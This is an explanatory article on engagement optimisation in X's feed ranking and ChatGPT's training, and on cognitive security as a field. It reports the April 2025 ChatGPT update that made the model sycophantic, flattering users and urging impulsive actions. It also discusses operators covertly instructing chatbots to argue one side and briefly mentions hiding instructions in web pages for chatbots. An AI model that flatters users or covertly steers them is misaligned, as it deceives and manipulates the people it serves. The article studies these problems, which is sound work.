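# Engagement optimisation and cognitive security: how those who control feeds and chatbots can shape belief and attention

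## What is engagement optimisation, and who controls it?

Engagement optimisation means choosing or training a system's outputs to raise predicted engagement, which is measured user activity such as clicks, replies, watch time, return visits and thumbs-up ratings. Social media companies have long ranked their feeds this way, and companies that run chatbots now use some of the same signals. Feeds and chatbots supply much of what people read and answer many of their questions, so tuning them can change what people pay attention to and believe. Cognitive security is the field that studies this problem and how to protect people's beliefs, attention and decisions from unwanted influence.

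Chatbots and feeds have very large audiences. According to Sacra, which researches companies for investors, an OpenAI product lead said on 2 November 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. The figure was 900 million in late February, CTV News reported. Feeds reached that scale much earlier, with Facebook passing a billion monthly users in 2012.

### One user and two systems

Suppose a woman's town council has proposed a parking charge, and she wants to know whether it would force shops in the centre to close. She opens the social network X over breakfast and asks ChatGPT her question in the evening.

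X's "For You" feed mixes posts from accounts she follows with posts from strangers. According to X's notes to its published code, a model predicts how likely she is to reply to, repost or like each post, among other actions, and the post's score is a weighted combination of those predictions. The company chooses the weights. In the 2023 version, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so a predicted reply counted as much as 27 predicted likes. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of the ranking system, reports that X cut the reply weight to 5.0 in the weights it published in August 2026. If the other weights stayed the same, posts that start arguments about parking then ranked lower relative to posts that people merely like, even if her own tastes had not changed.

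ChatGPT writes responses rather than ranking posts, and most of its tuning happens before a user types anything. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. During training, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and OpenAI updates the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts. In an April 2025 update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before a release, it also gives the candidate model to a small number of users and compares their ratings and usage patterns with those for the existing model.

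The user did not choose what the feed or the chatbot is optimised for. She can follow other accounts or word her question differently, but she cannot change how much weight a reply gets in the feed's ranking or a thumbs-up gets in the chatbot's training.

### Engagement, satisfaction and benefit

Companies measure engagement because it is easy to count. It differs from satisfaction, which is whether the user says, when asked, that she wanted what she got. It also differs from benefit, which is whether she ended up better off, for instance better informed about the parking charge. Benefit is harder to observe. A user may reply furiously to a post she would rather not have seen, or enjoy a flattering answer that is wrong. Ammon News' *Amusing or addictive?* (2026), an explainer from the news agency AFP, says feed algorithms predict engagement with a post whether the user likes it or it "riles"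 her.

The best measurement of the gap between engagement and satisfaction comes from a study of Twitter (now X). In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets the engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They showed each person these tweets in random order and asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

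The study reports effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure a change relative to the ordinary spread of the outcome. On a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 SD moves something from the middle to above about 68% of the original group, while an effect of 0.06 SD moves it above about 52%.

In the study, the tweets selected by the ranking expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 SD. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 SD, but wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the platform. The ranking therefore raised engagement more clearly than it raised satisfaction. The study's sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

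*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) combined surveys of young American adults with tasks in which they arranged feeds. It attributes the mismatch to platforms operating as markets, where revenue depends on engagement and users have few ways to intervene.

Asking users what they want does not establish what benefits them, though. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by users' stated wishes, anger and partisanship fell, but mainly because people saw fewer tweets from the other political side. The April 2025 update to ChatGPT is a starker case. OpenAI launched it because users who tried it in testing seemed to like it, even though some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or flatter users at the expense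 of accuracy. By OpenAI's own account, the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

Three months later, OpenAI set out its aims in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign of usefulness. Return visits are still a form of engagement, and counting them doesn't show whether people return because the tool is useful or out of habit. In a 2026 business announcement, OpenAI cited total time spent, four times that of the next largest AI app, as evidence of its momentum. The two statements are compatible, because a company can advertise a number without training its models to raise it. Even so, time spent has commercial value to the people who decide what the model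 learns.

### Who the controllers are

A controller is anyone other than the user who can set or influence a system's objective, ranking, training or instructions. A platform's owner can change all four. Critics have repeatedly accused Elon Musk, who controls X, of increasing the reach of his own posts and those of accounts close to him, and many Republicans believed that the previous management was limiting the reach of theirs. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, expresses doubt that releasing part of the code can resolve such disputes, because the role of X's AI model, Grok, in ranking posts remains unclear. PPC Land reported that the January 2026 version relies on a model's predictions instead of hand-written features. Much of what determines a post's position is therefore in trained parameters, which outsiders cannot read as rules.

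The developer, meaning the company that trains the model, is often also the owner. Chatbots also have operators, businesses that build products on someone else's model and write instructions that their customers usually never see. (OpenAI's documents call operators "developers".) Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI's own rules override the operator's instructions, and the operator's instructions override the user's. In one of its examples, an operator instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks for the model's view, it answers "No" and gives an argument, whereas by default it would have presented a range of perspectives.

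OpenAI acknowledges that this user may not know about the instruction. It still allows operators broad latitude, short of certain kinds of intentional deception, but holds its own ChatGPT product to a stricter standard of objectivity. Its general argument for latitude is that operators who restrict users too much will lose out in an open market. This is plausible for restrictions that users notice, but much weaker for a slant, because users who don't know about it have no reason to leave.

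OpenAI announced the latest revision of its Model Spec in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), and the new version names human agency as one of five core values. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) gives the company's summary of that order, in which OpenAI sets boundaries and trains the models, operators direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits that OpenAI and operators set.

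Advertisers pay to reach users, which gives owners a reason to hold attention. Advertising is new to chatbots, but OpenAI reported that its advertising pilot passed $100 million in annualised revenue in under six weeks. States can use law to change what a system optimises for. Australia, for example, plans to require platforms to let users opt out of algorithmic ranking. States can also run covert accounts, and then they act like the last kind of controller, outsiders who exploit the system. Outsiders have no authority over a feed or a chatbot, but they can learn what kinds of post a feed promotes and write posts to provoke replies, or hide instructions in a web page for a chatbot to read.

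### Side effects and deliberate steering

Some influence on users is a side effect of an objective the controller chose for another reason. The sycophantic update is an example, since OpenAI was trying to make better use of feedback. In deliberate steering, the controller tries to move users towards a belief or action it has picked, as with the instruction on affirmative action.

Researchers study side effects and steering in different ways. They can look for side effects by comparing people who use a ranked feed with people who use a chronological one, so the findings describe systems that companies ran. Real steering tends to be secret, so experimenters mostly study it by playing the controller themselves, for instance by telling a chatbot to argue for one side. Their findings show what a controller could achieve, but not how often anyone tries. Evidence of side effects is therefore weak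 support for a claim about steering, and vice versa.

A side effect can become steering over time, once the owner knows about it and chooses to keep it. An owner who discovers that a ranking makes people angrier, and keeps it because anger is profitable, has made a decision about users' states of mind. OpenAI, by contrast, began withdrawing its update three days after releasing it.

### Belief as a probability

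To say how much a message changes a belief, it helps to treat the belief as a probability. Bayes' rule states how a probability should move when evidence arrives. For a claim H and a piece of evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

Suppose the woman with the parking question thinks it 50% likely that the charge would close shops. She then reads a post from a shopkeeper who plans to leave. Suppose she had a 60% chance of seeing such a post if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. The top of the fraction is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The bottom, which covers both possibilities, is 0.30 + (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.45. Her belief should rise to 0.30 ÷ 0.45, or 67%. Any message that is twice as likely to reach her if the claim is true as if it is false should raise a 50% belief by the same amount.

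The calculation depends on why she saw the post. If the feed would have shown her a post from a departing shopkeeper whether or not the claim is true, because she always replies to such posts, then seeing one was equally likely in both cases and her estimate should stay at 50%. Few users know enough about how the feed selects posts to correct for this. If she took three such posts at face value, as independent evidence, her estimate would rise to 89%.

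Precision is how firmly a person holds a belief, defined formally as the inverse of the variance of the belief's probability distribution. Two residents may both expect ten shops to close, but one thinks any number from zero to twenty is possible, while the other is confident it will be between nine and eleven. The second resident's belief is more precise, so a new report should change it less.

Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. When a well-calibrated person rates claims as 60% likely to be true, about six in ten are true. A person might rate ten claims at 60%, six of which are true, then rate the same ten at 90% after a month of reading. Their calibration is now much worse, because they are more confident but still right about only six.

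Repetition can produce this result. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (Allred, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which people judged statements to be truer if they had seen them before, whether or not the statements were true. Each further exposure added to the effect, but by less than the one before. Rereading a post provides no new evidence, so under Bayes' rule it should not change the reader's belief. The experiments were laboratory tasks with little at stake, and the review notes continuing dispute over how well misleading information works at scale.

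### Persuasion, manipulation and autonomy

A controller can change someone's beliefs without doing anything objectionable. A chatbot informs the woman if it gives her the relevant facts on shop closures and leaves the conclusion to her. It persuades her if it openly argues that the charge is a bad idea and gives reasons she can check. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits her reasoning, for example by showing her stories of ruined shopkeepers late at night, when she is tired and upset, and leaving out the towns where trade grew. Coercion changes her options, for example by threatening to close her account unless she signs a petition. She may sign without changing her opinion.

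People disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, and four criteria recur.

- **Intent.** Ordinary usage supposes a manipulator with a purpose. But a ranking model has no purpose in the everyday sense, and a strict intent test would clear every side effect in advance. A looser test asks whether the training rewarded the influence.
- **Covertness.** People cannot resist what they cannot see. Yet a guilt trip can work on someone who recognises it perfectly well, and plenty of hidden influence is innocent, since any list has to put something at the top.
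- **Exploitation of weakness.** This covers the guilt trip, along with appeals to fatigue, fear or loneliness. The trouble is where to stop. A photograph of a boarded-up street stirs emotion and is also evidence.
- **Harm.** Regulators find harm easier to work with than states of mind. However, a person tricked into giving up smoking has still been tricked, which suggests that harm bears on how bad a manipulation is more than on whether it happened.

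Whether something counts as manipulation can depend on the test used. The sycophantic ChatGPT update was arguably manipulative under the exploitation test, because it worked through people's liking for agreement, but not under the intent test, because it was an accident of training. OpenAI's 2025 rules forbid the assistant from steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", but they let an operator supply the agenda. Under these rules, steering can include concealment, selective emphasis and refusal to discuss a topic.

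OpenAI bases that prohibition on autonomy, and calls forming opinions "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity". Roughly, a belief is autonomous if the person reached it by assessing the reasons themselves. One common test is whether they would keep the belief after learning exactly how they came to hold it. A belief that rests on hidden selection of what they saw fails this test. The test may be too strict, since people take many sound beliefs from parents and teachers without ever weighing them.

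The 2026 revision of the Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, warns against two opposite ways a model can fail to respect autonomy. It can optimise for immediate approval and ignore what people would want on reflection, or it can privately decide what they "really" want and substitute its own judgement for theirs. Feeds raise the same difficulty. In a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, cited by Ammon News, only one in five said they would switch off personalised recommendations if they could. The low figure may reflect a considered choice, or it may be partly a result of the feeds themselves, and the survey cannot show which.

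## What is cognitive security?

Cognitive security grew out of computer security and still uses much of its vocabulary, such as attackers, vulnerabilities and exploits. In the 1990s, specialists worried that false information would fool machines. Later specialists worried that it would fool the people using them, and military planners then extended the concern to whole populations.

### From semantic attacks to cognitive warfare

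In *What Is Information Warfare?* (1995), the American defence analyst Martin Libicki described the semantic attack, in which a system keeps running and seems to work correctly but gives answers that no longer match reality. One of his examples was a server that collects patient histories from doctors and computes which drugs work. An attacker who fed it false histories could make a useless drug look effective. Libicki was not very worried, because few such servers existed and he expected human overseers to notice false data that a computer would accept.

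Libicki treated human judgement as a safeguard, but *Cognitive hacking*, a 2002 article by computer scientists at Dartmouth College, treated it as the target. A longer chapter, also titled *Cognitive Hacking* (Cybenko, Giani and Thompson, 2003), defined cognitive hacking as an attack through an information system that succeeds only if it changes what users perceive and do. Its main case was a hoax against Emulex, a technology company. In August 2000, a 23-year-old man posted a fake press release saying that Emulex had turned a profit into a loss and that its chief executive had resigned. News services repeated it without checking. The share price fell from $113 to $43 within about an hour, then recovered almost fully by the end of the day. Computer security traditionally guarded against the unauthorised disclosure, alteration or withholding of information, and a false press release did not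 fit well into any of these categories.

Rand Waltzman, who had run a large social media research programme for the Pentagon, applied the idea to mass audiences. He called for a national centre for cognitive security in 2015, in the Information Professionals Association's *Weaponization of the Information Environment*, and repeated the call to senators in 2017. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 115-426*, he compared an ordinary "denial of service" attack, which floods a server with empty messages until it fails, with a cognitive one, which overwhelms people with messages. In December 2011, opponents of the Russian government used a Twitter hashtag to organise a demonstration. Government supporters posted rubbish under the same hashtag at ten tweets a second, burying the organisers' instructions. Twitter did not intervene, because the posts broke none of its rules.

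Waltzman's written statement also distinguished the new field from the study of scams in computer security. Cognitive security dealt with large groups of people instead of a few individuals, and with influence as an end in itself rather than as a means of breaking into a computer. It also put more weight on quantitative measurement.

Military organisations have since developed the idea of cognitive warfare. A 2021 article from NATO describes its aim as changing how people think and act, as well as what they think. According to the article, this does not require falsehoods, since selectively leaking a genuine document can be enough to cause dissension. The article also warns that feeds that serve agreeable stories to keep people engaged may divide a society into groups that are easier to set against each other. The term is still used loosely. *Definitional ambiguity in cognitive warfare*,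 a systematic review from 2026, found that about 85% of publications describe the deliberate targeting of human cognition for advantage, while only about 40% include new technologies in the definition.

"Cognitive security" also has an unrelated meaning. Allred and colleagues note that some engineers use the term for AI that applies human-like reasoning to cybersecurity. In that usage, "cognitive" describes the software, which protects a computer network.

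### What the definitions protect, and from whom

*Cognitive Security* (Ask et al., 2025) gives the broadest definition, "the state of having trusted boundaries protecting cognitive assets" against unauthorised influence or access. Cognitive assets include a person's thinking, AI systems, nervous systems and the ways organisations make decisions. For the woman with the parking question, they would include her own reasoning, the town council's procedures and the chatbot she consults. *Smoke and Mirrors* (Catena, Ditrych and Kovalčíková, 2025), a brief for the European Union Institute for Security Studies, limits the term to human perception and decision-making. It treats cognitive security as a property of individuals and pairs it with resilience, a property of societies.

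Catena and colleagues focus mainly on hostile states, above all Russia. *Cognitive Warfare* (2026) proposes a military framework that ties protection even more closely to conflict. Its cognitive defences protect minds "in pursuit of sustained advantage" over an adversary. They succeed if commanders and staff keep making timely, accurate decisions, even while enemy narratives circulate.

AI researchers tend to define cognitive security without mentioning an adversary. *Position: AI Development Should Prioritize Cognitive Security* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, defines it as the protection of human cognitive processes from "hazardous influence". The paper argues that research on such influence is fragmented and that developers of generative AI should prioritise protection against it.

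In May 2026, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt defined cognitive security more simply still, as people's ability to keep control of what they believe and do. He expects this ability to weaken as AI systems become more persuasive and better at producing false evidence. Governments, advertisers and developers who want engagement have reasons to exploit that weakness. Many of the people harmed so far were already vulnerable, such as children, the elderly and people with mental illness. But Steinhardt points to exceptions, including a finance employee at the engineering firm Arup who transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. He thinks that in the worst case everyone could become vulnerable.

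### A threat model for a feed and a chatbot

A threat model sets out what someone could attack, who would do it and how. *An Introduction of System-Scientific Approaches to Cognitive Security* (Huang and Zhu, 2023) adapts the method to human cognition. It sorts vulnerabilities into those of perception, attention, memory and reasoning, and harms by the three traditional goals of computer security. Confidentiality fails when someone tricks a person into revealing a secret, integrity fails when someone biases the person's thinking, and availability fails when someone exhausts their attention. In 2011, for example, Sony's security staff were dealing with a flood of traffic and missed the theft of 77 million customers' personal data.

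Separating these mechanisms matters because they need different remedies. A fact-check may correct a false belief but does not help an exhausted reader. Small Wars Journal similarly argues against treating all hostile influence as a single threat.

The table below applies a threat model to the parking question, with two invented attackers. One is a group opposed to the charge that runs fake shopkeeper accounts on the feed. The other is a car park company that operates a shopping assistant chatbot and has secretly instructed it to argue against the charge.

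| | Feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Her estimate of the risk to shops, and her attention | Her judgement of the evidence, and her decision whether to sign a petition |
| Attacker | The group behind the fake accounts | The car park company |
| Access | Public posts, which the ranking promotes if they attract replies | The hidden instruction, plus whatever she reveals while chatting |
| Vulnerability | She takes repeated stories for independent evidence | She trusts a fluent answer and cannot see what it omits |
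| Effect | She becomes more certain without better evidence | She hears one side and signs |
| Measure | Her estimate and confidence, compared with those of similar people who did not see the posts | Accuracy, confidence and signatures among people randomly assigned the instructed or the ordinary assistant |

Without the fake accounts and the hidden instruction, the feed may still promote angry posts by real shopkeepers because they attract replies, and a chatbot may still agree with her too readily because users reward agreement. Her belief could change just as much, but there is no attacker to identify. Access is no longer a breach either, because the company runs the system and she accepted its terms. It is therefore unclear whether the influence is unauthorised under Ask and colleagues' definition.

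Huang and Zhu distinguish security from reliability, which is a system's ability to keep doing its job despite errors and disturbances. They would class a problem with no attacker as one of reliability. That category fits engagement optimisation poorly, because a ranking system that raises engagement is doing the job its owner gave it. The system also resembles the attacker in their model, who studies a target, observes the response and adapts.

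It makes more sense to treat the objective itself as a hazard, and examine who set it and what it does to users, than to classify the controller as an attacker or the ranking as a vulnerability. The definitions based on hazardous influence or loss of control allow for this. Putting the controller in the attacker's place in the table would misdescribe a side effect like OpenAI's sycophantic update. If the ranking counted as a vulnerability that outsiders exploit, which is close to NATO's view, it would matter only when an outsider used it, even though the user's belief changes either way.

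Influence is also harder to measure when there is no attacker. Researchers can compare a feed containing fake accounts with the same feed without them, but they have no neutral ranking to compare with an engagement-based one, because even a chronological feed favours people who post often.

### Measuring cognitive security

Most experiments on misinformation measure how people judge the truth of statements, but not what they do next. In their earlier review, Allred and colleagues cite an experiment in which people deliberately shared 16% of the headlines they had identified as false. They also point out that the usual definitions of cognitive security give researchers no way to tell how secure anyone is.

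In *Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative Modeling Framework*, Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose defining cognitive security as the degree to which people rely on accurate, constructive information over other information when they make judgements and decisions. Researchers could measure this by looking at whether people judge claims correctly, how they act and what they share. The word "constructive" excludes true information chosen to mislead, such as an accurate list of closed shops that omits all the new shops.

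The same researchers built a mathematical model of the process. A simulated person rates how true a statement is on a scale from one to six, assigning a probability to each rating. The person updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule when new information arrives, but can give some ratings more attention than others, which biases the result. The person then chooses an action based on its expected gains and losses, including social and emotional ones.

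To model the effect of repetition, the researchers directed more attention towards the "true" end of the scale. They then presented the same statement repeatedly, starting each round from the previous round's result. The simulated ratings rose much as they did in a laboratory experiment, with the model accounting for 86% of the variation (R² = 0.86). But the researchers had built in the bias towards "true", so the match shows only that their explanation could work. The model also suggests that people may share claims they think are false when the social reward outweighs the downside of being wrong. Feeds deliver many such rewards as likes and replies.

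Yin and Heng's *Rethinking Cognitive Security in the Age of Generative AI* lists four measures that their Stanford task force proposes for AI systems: conversion, persistence, dependence and provenance. These seem to refer to whether people change their minds, how long the change lasts, how much they come to rely on the system and where the influence came from. The task force also wants to catalogue product features that are open to abuse, as security researchers already catalogue software flaws. The field doesn't yet have an agreed measure that regulators could use to compare the safety of chatbots.

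Steinhardt proposes having simulated users talk with many models, to compare how the models behave under the same conditions. Large studies of real people would then measure how such behaviour affects them over time. He also wants independent evaluations, more openness about how companies train their models, and clearer legal liability for harm.

Critics replied that an accurate simulation of how AI affects people would also help someone find the best way to influence them. Steinhardt accepts that this risk is real but thinks it is small, because the simulated users need only be realistic enough to make a model behave as it would with a person in a short conversation. A company that wanted to optimise short-term influence could also already experiment on its own users, whereas outside evaluators have few or none. This is a good answer for large companies, but it is less convincing for a small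 propaganda group, which also lacks users to experiment on and so would benefit from the simulation just as evaluators would.

Human studies are also difficult, because few people would volunteer for an experiment that might make them delusional, and an ethics board would be unlikely to allow it. Researchers can avoid this problem by removing exposure instead of adding it, as economists did when they paid randomly chosen users to stop using Facebook. This approach will become harder to use with chatbots if few people are willing to give them up.

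### Objections to the security frame

Security practitioners have taken the comparison with computers far. Schneier on Security's *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security* (2026) recommends an essay by K. Melton, in which a "NeuroCompiler" interprets what people sense before they are aware of it. According to Melton, most attacks on the mind take effect at this stage, which corresponds to the fast, automatic thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1. But engineers can check a real compiler against its specification, and nobody has a specification for a mind. Cybenko and colleagues quote the computer security researcher Carl Landwehr, who warned that it is "meaningless to ask" whether a system is secure without a precise definition of security.

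Steinhardt's definition has a related problem, because people do not fully control their beliefs, and a person nobody could influence would be unable to learn. Defenders of the idea can ask more modestly that people be able to manage what they are exposed to, and that they know about and consent to material designed to change their minds. A company could let the woman decide how the feed selects stories, even though she cannot decide whether a shopkeeper's story will move her.

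Someone also has to judge which influence is unwanted. *Defining Comprehensive Cognitive Security in the Digital Era*, a literature review, describes a state in which "undesired malign influence" cannot alter human cognition. Users may be poor judges of this, because successful manipulation may leave them pleased with the result. Catena and colleagues recommend a checklist that covers deception about a message's source or purpose, intent to harm, disruption out of proportion to any benefit, and covert interference in society. A Russian campaign that clones newspaper websites meets all four criteria. Engagement-based ranking may be opaque and disruptive, but it usually involves no intent to harm or covert plan to destabilise anything. Advertising has been a difficult case from the start. Cybenko and colleagues exclude it from cognitive hacking but admit that the boundary is hard to draw.

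The category can be useful even if some cases are hard to classify. Courts distinguish fraud from exaggerated sales talk without a complete theory of persuasion, largely by examining what the seller knew, said and concealed. A similar test for feeds and chatbots would examine the conduct of whoever controls them, without requiring anyone to rule on which opinions users ought to hold.

The fear that governments would police opinion has some basis in the field's own proposals. NATO's article recommends a monitoring system that would track the origin, topic and sentiment of social media posts and alert officials to suspected campaigns. Such a system could easily flag citizens who oppose a policy for their own reasons. *Cognitive Sovereignty and the Neurosecurity Governance Gap* (2026) defines its subject as the capacity of "a state or individual" to protect neural processes from outside interference.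 State and individual can conflict, since criticism that a citizen sees as information may look like interference to the government. Waltzman anticipated part of the problem. He wanted the US government to fund his centre for its first five years, but conceded that this could make it look like an arm of the government, and suggested private foundations and international bodies as an alternative. *The Future of Cognitive Security as the new SIXTH Domain Battleground*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), warns that very restrictive responses can undermine what they are meant to protect.

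Catena and colleagues say they are not promoting an incontestable truth, because cognitive security concerns how people process information. They want more attention paid to people's own predispositions, to balance research that concentrates on algorithms. This focus lowers the risk of an official truth, but it also shifts responsibility towards users. If the problem is the woman's biases, the remedy is to train her, and the company that decides how much a reply counts doesn't have to change anything.

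Yin and Heng give a better defence of the security frame. They write that security, in its technical sense, implies continuing attention to design, vulnerability and repair. For a feed, that would mean inspecting its objective and testing its effects, neither of which requires a list of forbidden opinions.

### Epistemic security and cognitive liberty

Some researchers prefer the term epistemic security, meaning a society's ability to produce reliable information, circulate it and use it in decisions. It covers shared institutions such as local newspapers, universities and statistical offices, and it can fail without an attacker. If the town's newspaper closed and nobody counted empty shops any more, the woman would find it harder to answer her question, even though nobody had tried to influence her. The idea is less useful when a feed holds her attention for hours with posts that are all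 true.

Cognitive liberty is a person's right to decide what happens in their own mind, including the right to refuse attempts to alter it. The individual decides which influence is unwanted, and the right limits governments as well as companies. Chile took a rights-based approach in 2021 by amending its constitution to protect brain activity and the information that devices extract from it. *Chile's 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment* discusses this protection in connection with neurotechnology, which can reach processes below conscious thought. Such a right is harder to apply to a feed, which influences people by showing them other people's speech, usually after they have accepted its terms of service.

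Yin and Heng considered cognitive liberty but chose security because it better fits technologies that people may build with malicious intent or adapt for harmful influence. That reason is weaker for engagement optimisation, where often nobody intends harm. The security approach is still useful there because it calls for routine testing, which can reveal effects that users have not noticed and so cannot exercise a right against.

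## What do engagement-ranked feeds select?

An engagement-ranked feed shows the posts that a model expects to draw the most reactions. On Twitter in 2023, these posts were angrier and more hostile to the other political side than those in a chronological feed. This difference comes partly from how people react and partly from how the platform turns predicted reactions into a ranking.

### How a feed chooses posts

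When the woman with the parking question opens X, the system first gathers candidate posts. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* describes how this process worked in the code Twitter published in March 2023. The system collected about 1,500 posts, roughly half from accounts the user followed and the rest from strangers. A simple model narrowed this pool. A larger neural network then used several thousand facts about the user, the author and the post to predict how likely the user was to reply, repost, like, watch a video, open the author's profile or give negative feedback.

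The system combines these predictions into one score for each post and sorts the posts by score. Filters remove some posts, such as those from accounts she has blocked. X then shows her the resulting feed and logs what she does, and later versions of the model are trained on these logs. But the logs record her reactions only to posts she saw, so the model gets little evidence about posts it wrongly ranked too low to appear.

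In symbols, with p for the predicted probability of each reaction and w for its weight, the score is:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Suppose her feed is ranking two posts about the parking charge. In one, a local reporter summarises what happened to shops in three towns that introduced a charge. In the other, a stranger accuses the council of wanting to kill the high street. The table shows both posts' scores under the 2023 weights, using invented probabilities and only three kinds of reaction.

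| Reaction | Weight | Reporter's summary | Stranger's accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 12% chance, 0.060 points | 6% chance, 0.030 points |
| Repost | 1.0 | 3% chance, 0.030 points | 3% chance, 0.030 points |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% chance, 0.135 points | 4% chance, 0.540 points |
| **Score** | | **0.225** | **0.600** |

The accusation ranks higher, although she is only half as likely to like it. X cut the reply weight to 5.0 in August 2026. If the other two weights stayed the same, the accusation would still score higher, at 0.26 to 0.14.

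Negative feedback counts against a post in the same sum. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points out that the 2023 formula gave it a high weight, so users could improve their feeds by marking posts they did not want. This works only if people mark those posts, and someone infuriated by the accusation may reply to it instead, which raises the score of similar posts.

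### Trading likes for replies

The score is a sum, so a post that draws few reactions of one kind can make up for it with more of another. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* calls this engagement fungibility. At the 2023 weights, a reply counts as much as 27 likes, however few replies a post is likely to draw. A joke about the council that nobody would reply to could therefore match the score of the reporter's summary if the woman had a 30% chance of liking the joke and a 7.5% chance of reposting it.

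The study classes likes and reposts as quick reactions, since they take one click, and replies and quote posts as reflective, since people have to read something and then write. It proves that any scoring rule with fixed exchange rates between the two classes ranks posts in the same order as some weighted sum. A company that changes its weights therefore changes how many likes a reply is worth, but enough likes can still make up for having no replies.

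According to the study, this helps unreliable sources. Among tweets about the 2024 US election with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of all replies, reposts and quotes for tweets that linked to low-credibility sites, and 46% for tweets that linked to mainstream news.

The researchers then rebuilt the 2023 ranking system and simulated how tweets would spread under different rules. About three-quarters of the 2,083 sets of weights they tried shifted exposure towards low-credibility tweets. X's August 2026 weights made no statistically detectable difference. A rule that held back posts with few predicted replies and quotes reduced the low-credibility tweets' share of exposure by a relative 5% to 8% at the settings the study recommends.

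The study's title overstates this result. On the real platform, low-credibility tweets received on average only about a third as many impressions as mainstream ones. Their only advantage was that they received more impressions than they would have if the ranking had required replies.

It is also doubtful that replies are reflective. A reply can be an insult, and the stranger's accusation ranks first in the table because of its replies. The researchers got similar results when they divided the reactions in three other ways. But their simulated users never adapted, and real people who want a large audience would probably write more posts that provoke replies.

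### X's ranking system now

X has replaced the model that predicts users' reactions to posts. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that the January 2026 version uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from xAI's language model Grok-1. In May 2026, X still described a post's final score as a weighted combination of the predicted reactions.

The weights keep changing. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"), says that X's working weights were published on 13 August.

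Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* is an unofficial reading of a later release, from after 24 November. It lists a weight of 0.708 for a like, 20 for a reply between two people who follow each other, and −55.72 for "not interested", which was −43.2 in August. At these weights, a 1% chance that a user would mark a post "not interested" cancels a 79% chance that they would like it.

X has also added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. X says that if a post is labelled as fishing for replies, predicted replies don't count towards its score. Mick could not confirm that this rule was active, because one switch is missing from the public code. If it is active, X no longer treats all replies alike. That would address part of the problem with the reporter's summary and the stranger's accusation, though the system would still have to distinguish provocation from honest questions.

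X's feed may soon give more weight to reading. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), Musk said in October that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether users finish reading a post. This could favour the reporter's summary over a one-line accusation, though people also read long false stories to the end.

### What Twitter amplified in 2023

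Published weights do not show which kinds of post rank highest, but Milli and colleagues studied this on Twitter in February 2023 by comparing ranked and chronological timelines. Participants had to be regular users who followed at least 50 accounts. They installed a browser extension that collected their ranked tweets and covered the page while it ran, so they did not see the tweets until the survey.

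For each tweet, participants rated the author's emotions and their own. If they considered a tweet political, they also judged its leaning, said whether the author was hostile to the other political side, and reported how the tweet made them feel about each side.

The ranked timeline contained more partisan tweets and more hostility towards the other side, both by 0.24 SD, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Anger increased more, especially among political tweets, whose authors expressed 0.75 SD more anger, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to about the 77th.

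After reading ranked political tweets, readers felt worse about the other side by 0.17 SD and slightly better about their own by 0.08 SD. Across all tweets, they felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier. The researchers had expected less anger and sadness because they assumed that people return to a platform that makes them feel good.

The researchers also had the language model GPT-4 judge the tweets and found a similar pattern, so participants' own politics probably did not produce the result. Participants wanted the political tweets in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological feed, so Twitter was not simply giving them the arguments they would have chosen.

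The audit compared complete timelines, and only the ranked one included posts from accounts users didn't follow. The extra anger could therefore have come from which posts were considered as well as from how they were scored.

It also describes a system that X has since replaced, so the effect today could be smaller or larger. The comparison may understate the ranking's effect even for 2023, because people follow accounts they discover through the ranking, and authors learn which posts do well. Both would have made the chronological timeline more like the ranked one.

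### Ranking by what users say they want

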